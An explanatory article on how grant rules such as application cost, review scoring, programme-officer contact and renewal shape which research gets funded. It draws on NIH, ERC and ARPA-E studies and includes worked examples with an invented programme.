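# Grant Design and What It Selects For in Scientific Research, with the Case of AI Alignment

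## What a grant mechanism is and how it selects

A scientific grant is money that a funder pays in advance for research whose result nobody can specify. Governments and charities fund fields from cancer biology to AI alignment this way. (AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.) A *grant mechanism* is the set of rules by which a funder invites, chooses, pays, supervises and renews research. Two funders with equal budgets and the same goals can end up supporting quite different research if one pays for two years and the other for seven, because researchers adapt to the rules and because the rules make some projects more likely to be funded than others.

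### From call to renewal

Much of the evidence on grants comes from the R01, the standard project grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers usually choose their own topic for an R01 and may propose almost any biomedical question. A funder that wants particular topics studied can instead name them in a *request for proposals*. In either case, the applicant may talk to a *programme officer*, an employee of the funder who advises applicants, recommends or decides awards, and monitors the funded work.

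NIH sends each application to a committee of outside scientists. At least three of them write critiques and score the proposal from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The committee normally discusses the better-scoring half, then every member enters a final score, and NIH averages these scores to get the *panel mean*. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round and lowers the share discussed in most meetings to 30–35%.

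The simplest way to turn scores into awards is to rank proposals by panel mean and fund them in order until the money runs out. The *funding line* is the point in the ranking below which proposals get nothing. About half of NIH's institutes used one until NIH (2025) ended the practice, starting with the January 2026 round. Programme officers now consider the full reviews alongside priorities, career stage and geography, and the institute's director decides, according to a webinar held by NIH (2026). Most published research on NIH grants dates from before this change.

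*Decision time* is the time from submission to the result. UC Davis Health's *grants process overview* places review in months two to eight after submission, and AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the wait for an award has since grown. The grant then lasts three to five years. An *award cycle* is the time from a grant's start to the review that decides whether it continues, and a *renewal* is a further award for the same line of work after that review. Most American life-science laboratories depend on repeated renewals, so the review at the end of a cycle matters to them from the start.

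### Why funders pay in advance

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe grants as upfront payments for output that no contract could fully specify. With a prize, the funder pays only for success but has to define success beforehand. Netflix could do that in 2006, when it offered $1 million for a measured improvement in its recommendation algorithm and drew more than 2,000 teams. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) gives the example of the Wolfskehl Prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was announced in 1908 and awarded to Andrew Wiles in 1997. Researchers competing for a prize also have to find their own funding for the work. A research contract specifies a deliverable. Institutes such as those of Germany's Max Planck Society pay scientists a salary for their time, and a director rather than an outside panel divides the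 budget among projects.

Grants suit work that is worth more to society than to any one firm and whose outcome nobody can describe at the start. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation gave Ronald Rivest, then an assistant professor, a grant titled "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used it to develop RSA, the cryptosystem that secure internet commerce came to depend on. A funder would probably not have known to offer a prize or contract for it.

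Azoulay and Li trace the earliest recorded grants to the French Academy of Sciences, which from 1831 turned part of its prize money into small "encouragements" for less established researchers. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation paid for individual projects, but its officers chose them at their own discretion, without open calls or peer review. (*Regranting*, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion, is a similar present-day practice.) The modern form dates from 1946, when US health officials moved expiring wartime research contracts to NIH and set up sixteen review committees to judge new applications. The National Science Foundation adopted investigator-initiated grants after 1950, and the European Research Council (ERC) did so after 2007. *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) describes NIH's pairing of researchers' own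 proposals with peer review as a model that agencies throughout the world have tried to copy.

### Three routes from rules to research

Researchers know more than a funder does about how good their proposals are, and the funder cannot watch everything they do with the money. Carnehl and colleagues call these problems hidden information and hidden action. The rules a funder writes to deal with them change the research in three ways.

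*Self-selection* is a change in who applies, or in what they propose, made in anticipation of the rules. Applying makes sense when pV > c, where p is the chance of winning, V is the award's value to the researcher, and c is the value of the time and effort that applying takes. Researchers who think their idea is unlikely to be funded are therefore more likely to stay away or propose something else. In a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a rapid programme for COVID-19 research, 78% said they would change their research significantly if the demands of funding agencies did not constrain them, though such statements are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

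A *selection effect* is a change to which projects or people get funded from a given pool of applicants. Reviewers' errors and the way a panel combines its scores can both cause selection effects.

An *incentive effect* is a change in what funded researchers do because of the terms of their award. Carnehl and colleagues explain it with a model by the economist Gustavo Manso, in which a researcher chooses between a safe project and one with unknown odds. If the funder rewards early success generously, the researcher takes the safe project. To get the researcher to take the uncertain one, the funder must tolerate early failure and reward long-run success.

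The remedy depends on whether a scheme loses unconventional work at the application stage or at review. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) cites studies of a French and a Swiss scheme meant to attract such work. Scientists with a record of novel research applied more often than others, but they were no more likely to win in France and less likely to win in Switzerland. A more inviting call would not have helped either scheme, because these scientists were already applying and the panels did not favour them.

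The routes also affect each other. Veugelers and colleagues followed ERC applicants and found that early-career researchers who reached the final stage but were rejected then did less highly novel work. The team cautiously interprets this as a lesson the researchers took from rejection. If that is right, selection in one round influences self-selection in the next.

### Risky is not the same as novel

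*Risky research* has a wide spread of possible outcomes, including failure. *Novel research* uses new ideas or new combinations of old ones. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives good reasons to separate the two, though funders and scholars often treat them as one. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion. Their idea was very novel but simple to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Research may also stay risky after it stops being novel. Judah Folkman's work on how tumours recruit blood vessels looked so uncertain and hard to build on that few scientists joined him for over a decade, and by then follow-on projects may no longer have counted as novel.

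Risk has several sources. The experiment may give a disappointing result, the team may fail to carry it out, a rival may publish first, or peers may reject a sound result, as doctors did with Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence for handwashing. When teams raced to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, the basic technique already existed. The risks were that the protein would not form properly and that another team would finish first.

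In a newer abstract of their paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as choosing beforehand a project whose outcomes spread more widely, or are less well understood, than those of the alternatives. On that definition, a project's success or failure does not prove whether it was risky, but researchers who study grants mostly have to infer the choice from the outcome.

Confusing risk with novelty makes findings look contradictory. Veugelers and colleagues measured risk by novelty and found that ERC applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that risky R01 projects did worse at renewal while novel ones did better. Both results can be true because the funders, stages and measures differ. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan replaced "risky" with "novel" in the title of the final version of their study, *Do funding agencies select and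 enable novel research* (2025).

A funder may want risky projects because it holds many at once. Azoulay and Li imagine 200,000 independent projects, each costing $1 million and each with a minute chance of curing cancer, and put the chance that at least one succeeds at 87%. (They print the individual chance as 0.00001%, which would give only 2%. Their result requires a chance of one in 100,000: 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000 ≈ 0.86.) A funder with enough money might reasonably support all of them, even though no sensible person would stake a career on one.

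### An invented programme, followed through

A hypothetical programme with $10 million a year receives 400 applications and makes 40 awards of $250,000. Its 10% success rate is harsh but realistic. The ERC funded about 4,400 of some 43,000 applications between 2007 and 2013, and NIH's overall rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in fiscal 2025, according to the pseudonymous scientist and blogger DrugMonkey (2026) in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*.

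Suppose 480 researchers could apply. Half have bold ideas, meaning risky in the sense above, and half have safe ones. The programme and all its rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Bold | Safe | Bold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an idea they could propose | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| Apply | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Win an award | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Win a renewal | 4 | 13 | 24% |

No single step looks severe. Two-thirds of the bold researchers apply, compared with all of the safe ones. The panel funds 7.5% of bold applications and 11.7% of safe ones. If it had funded both groups at the same rate, the bold group would have won 16 awards instead of 12. At renewal the rates are 33% and 46%, and equal rates would have given the bold group about one more grant. The programme's staff might never notice, because with 400 applications, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the panel's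 in about one year in five.

The losses multiply, though. Compared with a safe idea, a bold one is 0.67 times as likely to reach the panel, then 0.64 times as likely to win an award, then 0.72 times as likely to have it renewed. Overall, a bold idea is 0.31 times as likely to get a second award. Of the original 240 bold ideas, 1.7% get one, compared with 5.4% of the safe ones.

The panel's leaning can also explain part of the shortfall in applications. If the effort of applying is worth a tenth of the award's value to a researcher, applying is worthwhile with an 11.7% chance of winning but not with 7.5%. The bold researchers who still apply need less effort to do so or are more optimistic about their chances. The table leaves out incentive effects because it counts all 12 bold winners as doing the work they proposed. If three of them switched to safer experiments to have results to show at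 renewal, bold work would make up 9 of the 40 funded projects before any renewal panel had met.

The arithmetic shows that a funder's share of bold projects can fall by half even when no single decision looks unreasonable. But 24% may not be too low, because some bold ideas are bad and scientists can be overconfident about their own. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that society may gain from holding risky projects to a higher standard, but they argue that the standard may be too high, especially in novel fields.

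### Two limits on the evidence

Someone with only the invented programme's award records would start at the third row of the table, with 12 bold grants and 28 safe ones. They could measure the gap at renewal but not any selection before the awards. Azoulay and Greenblatt were in roughly this position. Their public data cover 103,164 R01 cycles between 1980 and 2015, all of them funded, so they call the penalty they measure a lower bound. That is plausible, but it assumes that the first review also penalises risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt also had to drop grants that produced no publications, which removes the most complete failures. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed that NIH use its own records of all applications to find out whether the penalty already exists at the first award.

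Application records would still leave out the 80 bold researchers who never applied. Veugelers and colleagues had data on rejected ERC applicants, so they could separate selection from the effect of holding a grant, but they could not model the decision to apply. As a rough check, they found that 1.01% of the applicants' earlier papers were among the most novel 1% worldwide, almost exactly the expected share. Novel researchers were apparently not avoiding the ERC, but this check cannot show whether applicants left their most novel ideas out of their proposals.

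It is also hard to tell what a grant achieved without comparing funded researchers with unfunded ones. Azoulay and Li give the example of a scientist who, two years into a grant, has trained three students and published ten more articles. She might have done most of this without the grant. Rejected applicants are a fair comparison only if they resemble the winners, which is the argument for choosing some winners at random. Even then, a grant that helps one scientist may not help the field if it only lets her publish before a rival with the same idea.

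Most of these studies measure outcomes by citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given one. Citations are easy to collect and correlate with later breakthroughs, but they measure attention, which unusual work tends to receive late. Veugelers and colleagues report that highly novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals, take longer to gain recognition and draw more of their citations from distant fields. These papers are more likely than others to end up among the most cited, and also among the least cited. A failed experiment that saves other laboratories years of effort may earn no citations or never be published.

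Other measures also have faults. Patent citations are closer to practical use, and over 40% of NIH grants lead to research that a private-sector patent cites, but they reveal little about the value of work with no market. Researchers will also supply whatever a funder counts. Azoulay and Li point to Chinese policies to promote patenting, which seem to have produced patents on unimportant work. In the invented programme, a citation count taken three years after the awards would probably make the 28 safe projects look better than the 12 bold ones, even if one of the bold ones eventually produced the most valuable result.

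## Writing the call and setting the cost of applying

A funder makes its first decisions when it writes the call for applications. It can leave the topic open or name one, set a deadline or take proposals all year, ask for two pages or fifty, and limit who may apply and how often. Researchers apply when the chance of winning times the value of the award exceeds the cost of applying (pV > c), so each choice matters partly because it changes c. The value and number of the awards seem to affect that cost more than the length of the form does.

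### How long applications take

For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (2026), Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues surveyed applicants to two British public funders, the Medical Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, in 2022 and 2023. The median lead applicant spent 25 working days on a proposal, and the median co-investigator spent six. Including the time of reviewers and panel members, they estimated that an application cost £24,445 on average, of which applicants bore 89%.

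That is only 3% of the average sum requested, but losing applications cost as much as winning ones. If C is the cost of one application, A the average award and s the success rate, the competition costs C/(sA) for every pound awarded. With an average request of £849,030 and a success rate of 23%, this comes to about 13%. The figure is rough, because only 11% of the people invited to the surveys replied. The medical council set fixed deadlines and the engineering council took proposals all year, yet the application costs for their standard grants were similar, at 12% and 13%. This is weak evidence because the two councils cover different fields, but it gives no sign that rolling entry saves applicants much time.

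Studies elsewhere found similar or heavier burdens. Danielle Herbert and colleagues surveyed people who applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2012 and found that a new proposal took 38 days on average and a resubmission 28, as reported in *Can't We Do Better?*, a cost-benefit analysis of proposal writing. Applicants' time alone was worth 14% of the money awarded. In *To Apply or Not to Apply*, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed American astronomers and psychologists and found that the average proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and the co-investigators 55, or about four working weeks in total.

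Suppose each of the 400 applications to the invented programme takes four weeks. Together they take 1,600 researcher-weeks, or 40 weeks for each of the 40 awards. If a researcher's week costs $2,500, the applicants' time is worth $4 million, or 40% of the $10 million awarded. That is three times the British share because the invented awards are smaller and the success rate is lower.

Some of the time spent applying is useful. About 80% of the British applicants said that applying had sharpened their thinking, and 85% said it had helped them find collaborators. Even so, 86% called the burden of the main application high or very high.

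### Why harder competition wastes more effort

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018) explains why the waste grows as awards become scarce. It treats a grant programme as a contest in which researchers bid with proposals.

Each researcher has a project worth v, measured in science produced. She knows v and the funder does not. She writes a proposal of strength x, which costs her c(v, x) in research she could have done instead. The cost rises with x, but it is lower for a better project, because it is easier to write a strong proposal about a good idea. Writing also improves the idea, which returns a share k of the cost. If η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, she picks the x that maximises

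vη(x) − (1 − k)c(v, x).

Suppose first that reviewers rank proposals perfectly and the funder can support a fraction p of the researchers who might compete. The weakest winning project has value v*. If its owner could win by giving up less than v*, researchers just below her would write stronger proposals to overtake her. The standard therefore rises until (1 − k)c = v*, where the weakest winner gives up as much science to write her proposal as the grant will let her do. Researchers with better projects have to meet the same standard, but they give up less to meet it and so gain on balance.

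When the funder makes fewer awards, v* moves up towards the best projects and that difference shrinks. Gross and Bergstrom chose their parameters for illustration, not from data. Put through their formulas for perfect review, those parameters give these results, on a scale where the best possible project is worth 1:

| Share of researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Science lost to applying, per award | Loss as a share of value |
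|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 58% |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 78% |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 88% |

As a smaller share of applicants wins funding, the funded projects get better, but the value lost in choosing them grows faster. In the limit, where many researchers compete for a single award, that loss equals the project's value and science gains nothing.

Reviewers make mistakes, which in this model helps when awards are scarce, because the best researchers have less reason to perfect a proposal if the panel cannot tell an excellent one from a very good one. If a grant also brings prestige or promotion, researchers will give up more science to win it, and the science lost to writing proposals can exceed what a programme with few awards contributes. Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery as one remedy.

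The model also explains why a shorter form may not save applicants any time. If a funder halves the work needed to reach any given strength, applicants put the saved time into stronger proposals and total effort stays the same. Gross and Bergstrom cite two cases as anecdotal support. The Australian council halved the length of its application in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on it. Two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) moved to short preliminary proposals in 2012, but this did not meaningfully reduce applicants' total workload.

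*Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants to a smaller Australian scheme spent only about seven days on a short form. This does not contradict the model, which would predict light effort for the scheme's small median budgets of about A$60,000 to A$75,000.

The model is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. The British estimate of 13% is far below the losses in the table, although it compares salaries with grant money instead of science with science. British applicants for the largest quarter of grants and for the smallest quarter both spent a median of 15 days, which is hard to reconcile with applicants putting more effort into larger grants.

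### Who stays away and who enters

An application that takes a lot of work deters some weaker candidates, which leaves the funder with less sorting to do. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by the economists Adda and Ottaviani in which researchers know their own merit and apply only if they expect to score well enough to justify the work. Making it easier to apply brings in people with weaker prospects. So does erratic reviewing, because the result then depends less on merit. A lottery can have the same effect, and the British Academy's applicant numbers grew after it adopted one. A bigger budget also attracts applicants. After the 2009 US stimulus raised research spending, applications grew faster than the money and success rates fell.

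How well the effort of applying sorts researchers depends on how closely that effort is linked to merit, and many other things affect it. Among the British applicants, the median time spent applying was 20 days for women and 15 for men, and 25 days for non-white researchers and 15 for white ones. Both differences remained when Pollitt and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. Researchers who had submitted one to three proposals in the past three years took 21 days, compared with 13 for the most frequent applicants. For an award of equal value, someone who needs 25 days to apply must have a two-thirds better chance of winning than someone who needs 15 for applying to be equally worthwhile. These figures come from people who applied, so they probably understate the burden on those who gave up.

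Applying also takes more work when the topic is new. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. No dataset or accepted measure exists, and building them might take the first year of the project. A rival who studies English-language systems already has preliminary results. If panels keep choosing the project that is further along, news systems in the smaller language will go unstudied because there is no earlier work to build on. A shorter application form would not help much, because most of the work is in building the dataset and the measure.

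### Paying researchers to change topic

Funders who issue requests for proposals rely on money to draw researchers to a neglected topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how strongly money attracts them. He compared the text of NIH's requests with scientists' earlier work, then estimated how similarity, money and expected competition affected the decision to apply.

Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The abstract of Myers's working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), states that NIH would have to offer four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation,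 which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference. The published abstract omits the figure but still describes the switching costs as large. In an example from a summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), a vaccine researcher making such a shift might keep the same animal and methods but study a different virus. The same summary says that many scientists returned to their earlier topics when the award ended.

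A request for proposals therefore mostly selects people who already work near the topic. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. But a funder cannot expect one call to create a field where few researchers are close to the subject. The funder would probably do better to word the call so that specialists in neighbouring fields can apply with small changes to their work, or to support people before they have settled on a specialty. The same holds for calls for alignment proposals.

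### When AI makes proposals cheap to write

A polished proposal used to show that its writer had spent time on it and knew the field. Large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, can now write a plausible narrative and a coherent work plan. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that polish is losing its value as a signal of competence while reviewers go on rewarding it, which leads to an arms race. Likewise, in Gross and Bergstrom's equations, if writing becomes easier for everybody, applicants produce stronger proposals for the same total effort.

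Once nearly every proposal reads well, though, extra work on the text no longer helps panels tell good ideas from weak ones, so they have to rely on something else, such as the applicant's record or preliminary data. If this makes their judgements noisier, Adda and Ottaviani's model predicts still more applications from people with weak projects. But AI also reduces the disadvantage of writing in a second language.

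The best evidence on how AI affects proposals comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained confidential NSF and NIH proposals from two large American universities, including rejected ones, and added all public awards from the two agencies. They estimated AI use from the wording of each abstract, then measured how much its content differed from what the same agency had funded the year before. When a researcher used more AI, the proposal tended to be more similar to recently funded work. Among awards, distinctiveness was about five percentile points lower at NSF and four at NIH when AI use was high rather than low.

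AI's house style does not seem to explain why proposals with high AI use are less distinctive. When a model rewrote abstracts from 2021, their measured distinctiveness hardly changed. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded, while at NSF there was no clear link. The study compares proposals by the same researcher, which rules out fixed differences in talent or style, but this does not establish cause, because researchers may rely more on AI when they propose something conventional. If AI does make proposals more conventional, it narrows the range of ideas that panels get to review.

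Applications are rising, but the cause is less clear. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports that the ERC received 7,710 proposals for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807, and that the expected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. The ERC had also widened eligibility from 2–7 years after the PhD to 0–10 years, so AI cannot explain the whole increase. The wider window does not explain the 37% growth in two years that ERC (2026) reports for its Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers. If lead applicants for Starting Grants still needed 25 days each, together they would spend about 517 days per award in the 2027 round, compared with 285 in the round before. AI has probably cut the hours per proposal, but the British survey is too old to show by how much.

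### Limits on applications

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has limited each lead investigator to six applications per calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. NIH's notice, reproduced on the website FR Tracker, cites evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications.

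NIH's six-application cap prevents extreme numbers of submissions but can do little about ordinary growth. Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications* gives the only available estimate, that the cap affects 1.3% of applicants. Nobody knows how many applications NIH would have received without it. Renewals and resubmissions count towards the cap, so a large laboratory near the limit may have to give up a new proposal in order to renew an existing grant.

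NIH also does not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original ideas, as quoted in the University of Rhode Island's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. This rule will be hard to enforce from the text alone. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words typical of AI in 221,425 funded abstracts and found that they became 27–54% more common after ChatGPT's release. By 2026 their frequency had fallen well below its peak at NSF and at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, but was still rising at NIH. Naser warns that newer models and more cautious writers could lower the count even if AI use did not fall.

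The ERC limits repeat attempts instead. Applicants for its Starting and Consolidator Grants who fail early in the review cannot reapply for the same grant for two years. In a model by the economist Azrieli, which Carnehl and colleagues summarise, such a ban leads researchers to hold back weak projects and wait for stronger ones. It also reduces competition, which leads some researchers to submit weak projects after all, and the funder may have to lower its standard to spend its budget. A ban could also discourage risky proposals if researchers expect panels to dislike them.

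UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would work with universities to hold down the number of bids for its busiest calls and would test early rejection by its own staff. In another British experiment that month, the organisers of a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call used AI to reject half the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reports that, after protests, they agreed to look at every application again.

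## Deciding how much funders and applicants talk

A funder also has to decide how much its staff will talk to applicants. In some schemes an applicant uploads a proposal and hears nothing until the result. In others a programme officer suggests the idea, comments on a draft, chooses the winner and then calls them every few weeks. A funder can learn things from conversation that a proposal leaves out, but conversation can also help people who already know the staff.

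### From a first enquiry to an invitation

Applicants would meet the first five forms of contact below in roughly this order. The sixth can replace the open call altogether.

| Form of contact | What it adds | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Informal enquiry | The applicant learns whether an idea fits before writing it up | People who know whom to ask |
| Short concept paper with feedback | The funder sees the idea early, and the applicant learns its weak points | People whose ideas are easy to explain briefly |
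| Interview | The funder sees how applicants answer objections | Confident, fluent speakers |
| Negotiation of the plan | Both sides learn which parts matter most and what they cost | Experienced teams with administrative help |
| Check-ins during the award | The funder learns early when work goes wrong | Projects with quick, visible results |
| Search for people who never applied | The funder finds ideas that no call reached | People in the staff's own networks |

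The right-hand column is mostly reasoning because researchers have seldom measured contact between funders and applicants. They have more often measured *discretion*, a funder's freedom to depart from reviewers' scores. Contact and discretion tend to go together, but either can occur without the other. For example, an officer can override a ranking without speaking to any applicant.

Even a brief enquiry could save a lot of work. Suppose an officer in the invented programme spends 20 minutes with each of the 400 applicants before they write anything, and persuades 100 of them that they have no chance. The calls take about 133 hours of staff time and save 400 researcher-weeks. But a bold idea is probably harder to explain in 20 minutes than a safe one. If the officer mostly turns away bold ideas, the loss won't appear in the award records.

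A concept paper puts the same exchange in writing, so applicants without contacts also get an answer. Concept papers do not always save work, as the NSF biology divisions found when they introduced preliminary proposals.

Inside knowledge can help applicants even when the formal rules treat everyone alike. The economist Danielle Li explains in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) that R01 applicants usually know who most of a review committee's long-serving members are. They can ask for the committee they prefer and usually get it, although most have only one or two suitable choices. A newcomer can also ask, but may not know which committee would be sympathetic.

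Before the Second World War, officers at American foundations such as Rockefeller used active search, keeping up personal contacts to learn which scientists and fields deserved support. Azoulay and Li report that these informal practices tended to strengthen scientific elites. Regranters, including those who fund AI alignment, risk the same effect because they also rely on people they know or can find.

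Funders can search for applicants more openly. In 1958 NIH set up a review committee for genetics, whose members judged proposals, organised symposia and published volumes on the field's methods. Within 20 years, applications in the field had grown about tenfold. Genetics would surely have grown without the committee, so the committee's contribution is unknown. But anyone could read the volumes, including people its members had never met.

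### How ARPA-E's directors choose

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a US agency that funds new energy technology. Congress created it in 2007 on the model of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that this model depends on giving programme directors the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them. ARPA-E's directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms. One ran a $35 million programme for cheaper and lighter electric-car batteries.

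Applicants to ARPA-E first send a concept paper. Outside experts comment on it, and ARPA-E then encourages some applicants to write a full proposal. Other outside experts score that proposal, and the applicant can reply to their comments. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. ARPA-E is not bound by the scores, so researchers can compare its choices with those a ranking by score would have produced.

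Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared ARPA-E's selections with reviewers' scores for 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. They left out open calls, where several directors shared the decision. Each proposal had three reviews on average, and ARPA-E selected 31% of them. If a programme selected nine proposals, for example, they counted any of the nine as "promoted" if its mean score was not among the programme's nine highest.

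Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted by this definition. The share would have been about 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so they gave the reviews some weight. One extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

Among proposals with the same mean score, directors also tended to choose those with more widely spread scores. The highest score mattered much more than the lowest, which suggests that directors wanted at least one reviewer to champion a proposal and did not mind if another disliked it. The evidence for this is moderate. When Goldstein and Kearney drop proposals with fewer than three reviews, the link with the spread of scores is no longer statistically significant, although the link with the highest score gets stronger.

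Reviewers' word choice also seemed to matter. A proposal that one reviewer in three called "creative" was about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with the same mean score that no reviewer called creative. But this could be a chance result, because Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words and "creative" appeared in only 2% of reviews.

Some of what looks like directors' discretion may come from their contact with applicants. Directors read the applicants' replies to reviewers, which Goldstein and Kearney did not have. A director who funded a low-scoring proposal may have trusted her own judgement, or the applicant may have answered the reviewers' objections. Directors also told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted several technical approaches in each programme. Outside reviewers saw too few proposals to judge that mix.

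### Whether the directors chose well

Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each finished project had produced a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial progress such as private investment. In 13 of the 15 main comparisons, promoted projects did about as well as the others. In the other two, projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results, though the evidence for the second gap was weaker.

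The comparison behind "about as well" is imprecise because 165 projects are too few. For projects with low mean scores, the patent estimate is compatible with anything from about 20 points worse to 25 points better. Even if the results were similar, the reason would be unclear. The directors may have spotted good projects that reviewers missed, or the scores may have been poor predictors. Directors also manage the projects they choose, so a director may have helped a favourite to succeed.

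The study cannot show whether discretion beat peer review, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals directors turned down would have achieved. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) points out that the study also does not compare discretion with other ways of spending the same money.

It shows even less about long-run results. The oldest projects had begun only six years before the data ended, while ARPA-E aims to change the energy system over decades. A few great successes could outweigh many failures, and neither would be visible yet. In a separate 2020 study, Goldstein and three other colleagues found that start-ups with ARPA-E funding were more innovative than other clean-energy start-ups, though they might still face a gap in investment. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, the agency objected that the comparison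 left out companies that grew out of university research it had funded.

### Changing projects after the award

The best direct evidence on contact between funders and applicants covers the period after an award. ARPA-E's directors and applicants agree on milestones, objectives and a budget before work starts, and the directors then follow the project closely. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists this active management as one of the agency's three defining features. By law, directors must recommend that the agency end projects that fail to meet expectations.

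Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used internal ARPA-E data to study these interventions in *Know when to fold ‘em*. Staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Most changes cannot have been cuts of the kind the legal duty suggests, because in the 165 finished projects the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

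Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This could be because directors correctly identified failing work or because cuts damaged sound projects, and only a comparison with similar projects that staff left alone could settle the question. Still, the ability to stop a project makes a risky choice cheaper. If a $2 million project has a 70% chance of failing, and a director can recognise failure halfway through and recover the remaining $1 million, the expected cost falls from $2 million to $1.3 million.

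Frequent contact with funders may lead researchers to avoid experiments that look bad at the next check-in. This could push work towards quick results, even in an agency whose directors like risk at the start. Advice need not have this effect if the researcher's funding does not depend on it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American medical charity, combines feedback with a lenient first renewal.

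### What reviewers know about their own field

Funders can get inside information by talking with applicants or by knowing their field. Li's NIH study examines whether knowing the field improves decisions or merely helps friends and allies.

In her model, an application has a quality Q that nobody observes directly. The committee gains Q if it funds the application and U if it uses the money elsewhere. A reviewer from outside the applicant's area wants what the committee wants, so she recommends funding when expected quality is above U. A reviewer from the same area also gets a private benefit B when the application wins, perhaps because she likes to see her specialty grow. She recommends funding when

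E(Q | what she knows) > U − B.

Because B lowers her standard, she recommends some applications the committee would be better off rejecting. But she also knows more, so she estimates Q more accurately. If B is too large, the committee learns nothing from her recommendation and ignores it.

Insiders' bias raises every application's chances, while their expertise widens the gap between strong and weak ones. Suppose a committee of outsiders funds 15% of weak applications and 25% of strong ones. Bias alone might raise these rates to 20% and 30%. Expertise alone might change them to 10% and 30%, because insiders are better at recognising both weak and strong work. With both, the rates would be 15% and 35%.

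To look for these traces, Li also needed to know the quality of rejected applications. R01 applicants often have most of the work done before they apply, so they publish it even if NIH turns them down. She matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications with papers that the same scientists published soon after the review, too early for the grant to have affected them, and counted the papers and their citations.

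Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. But NIH committees have both permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For applicants cited by more permanent members, more of the reviewers close to their field were influential.

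Each additional permanent committee member close to the applicant's work raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. Committees were also better at recognising quality among these applicants. Li estimated that treating applicants close to influential members like all the others would, on balance, lower the quality of funded research by 2–3%.

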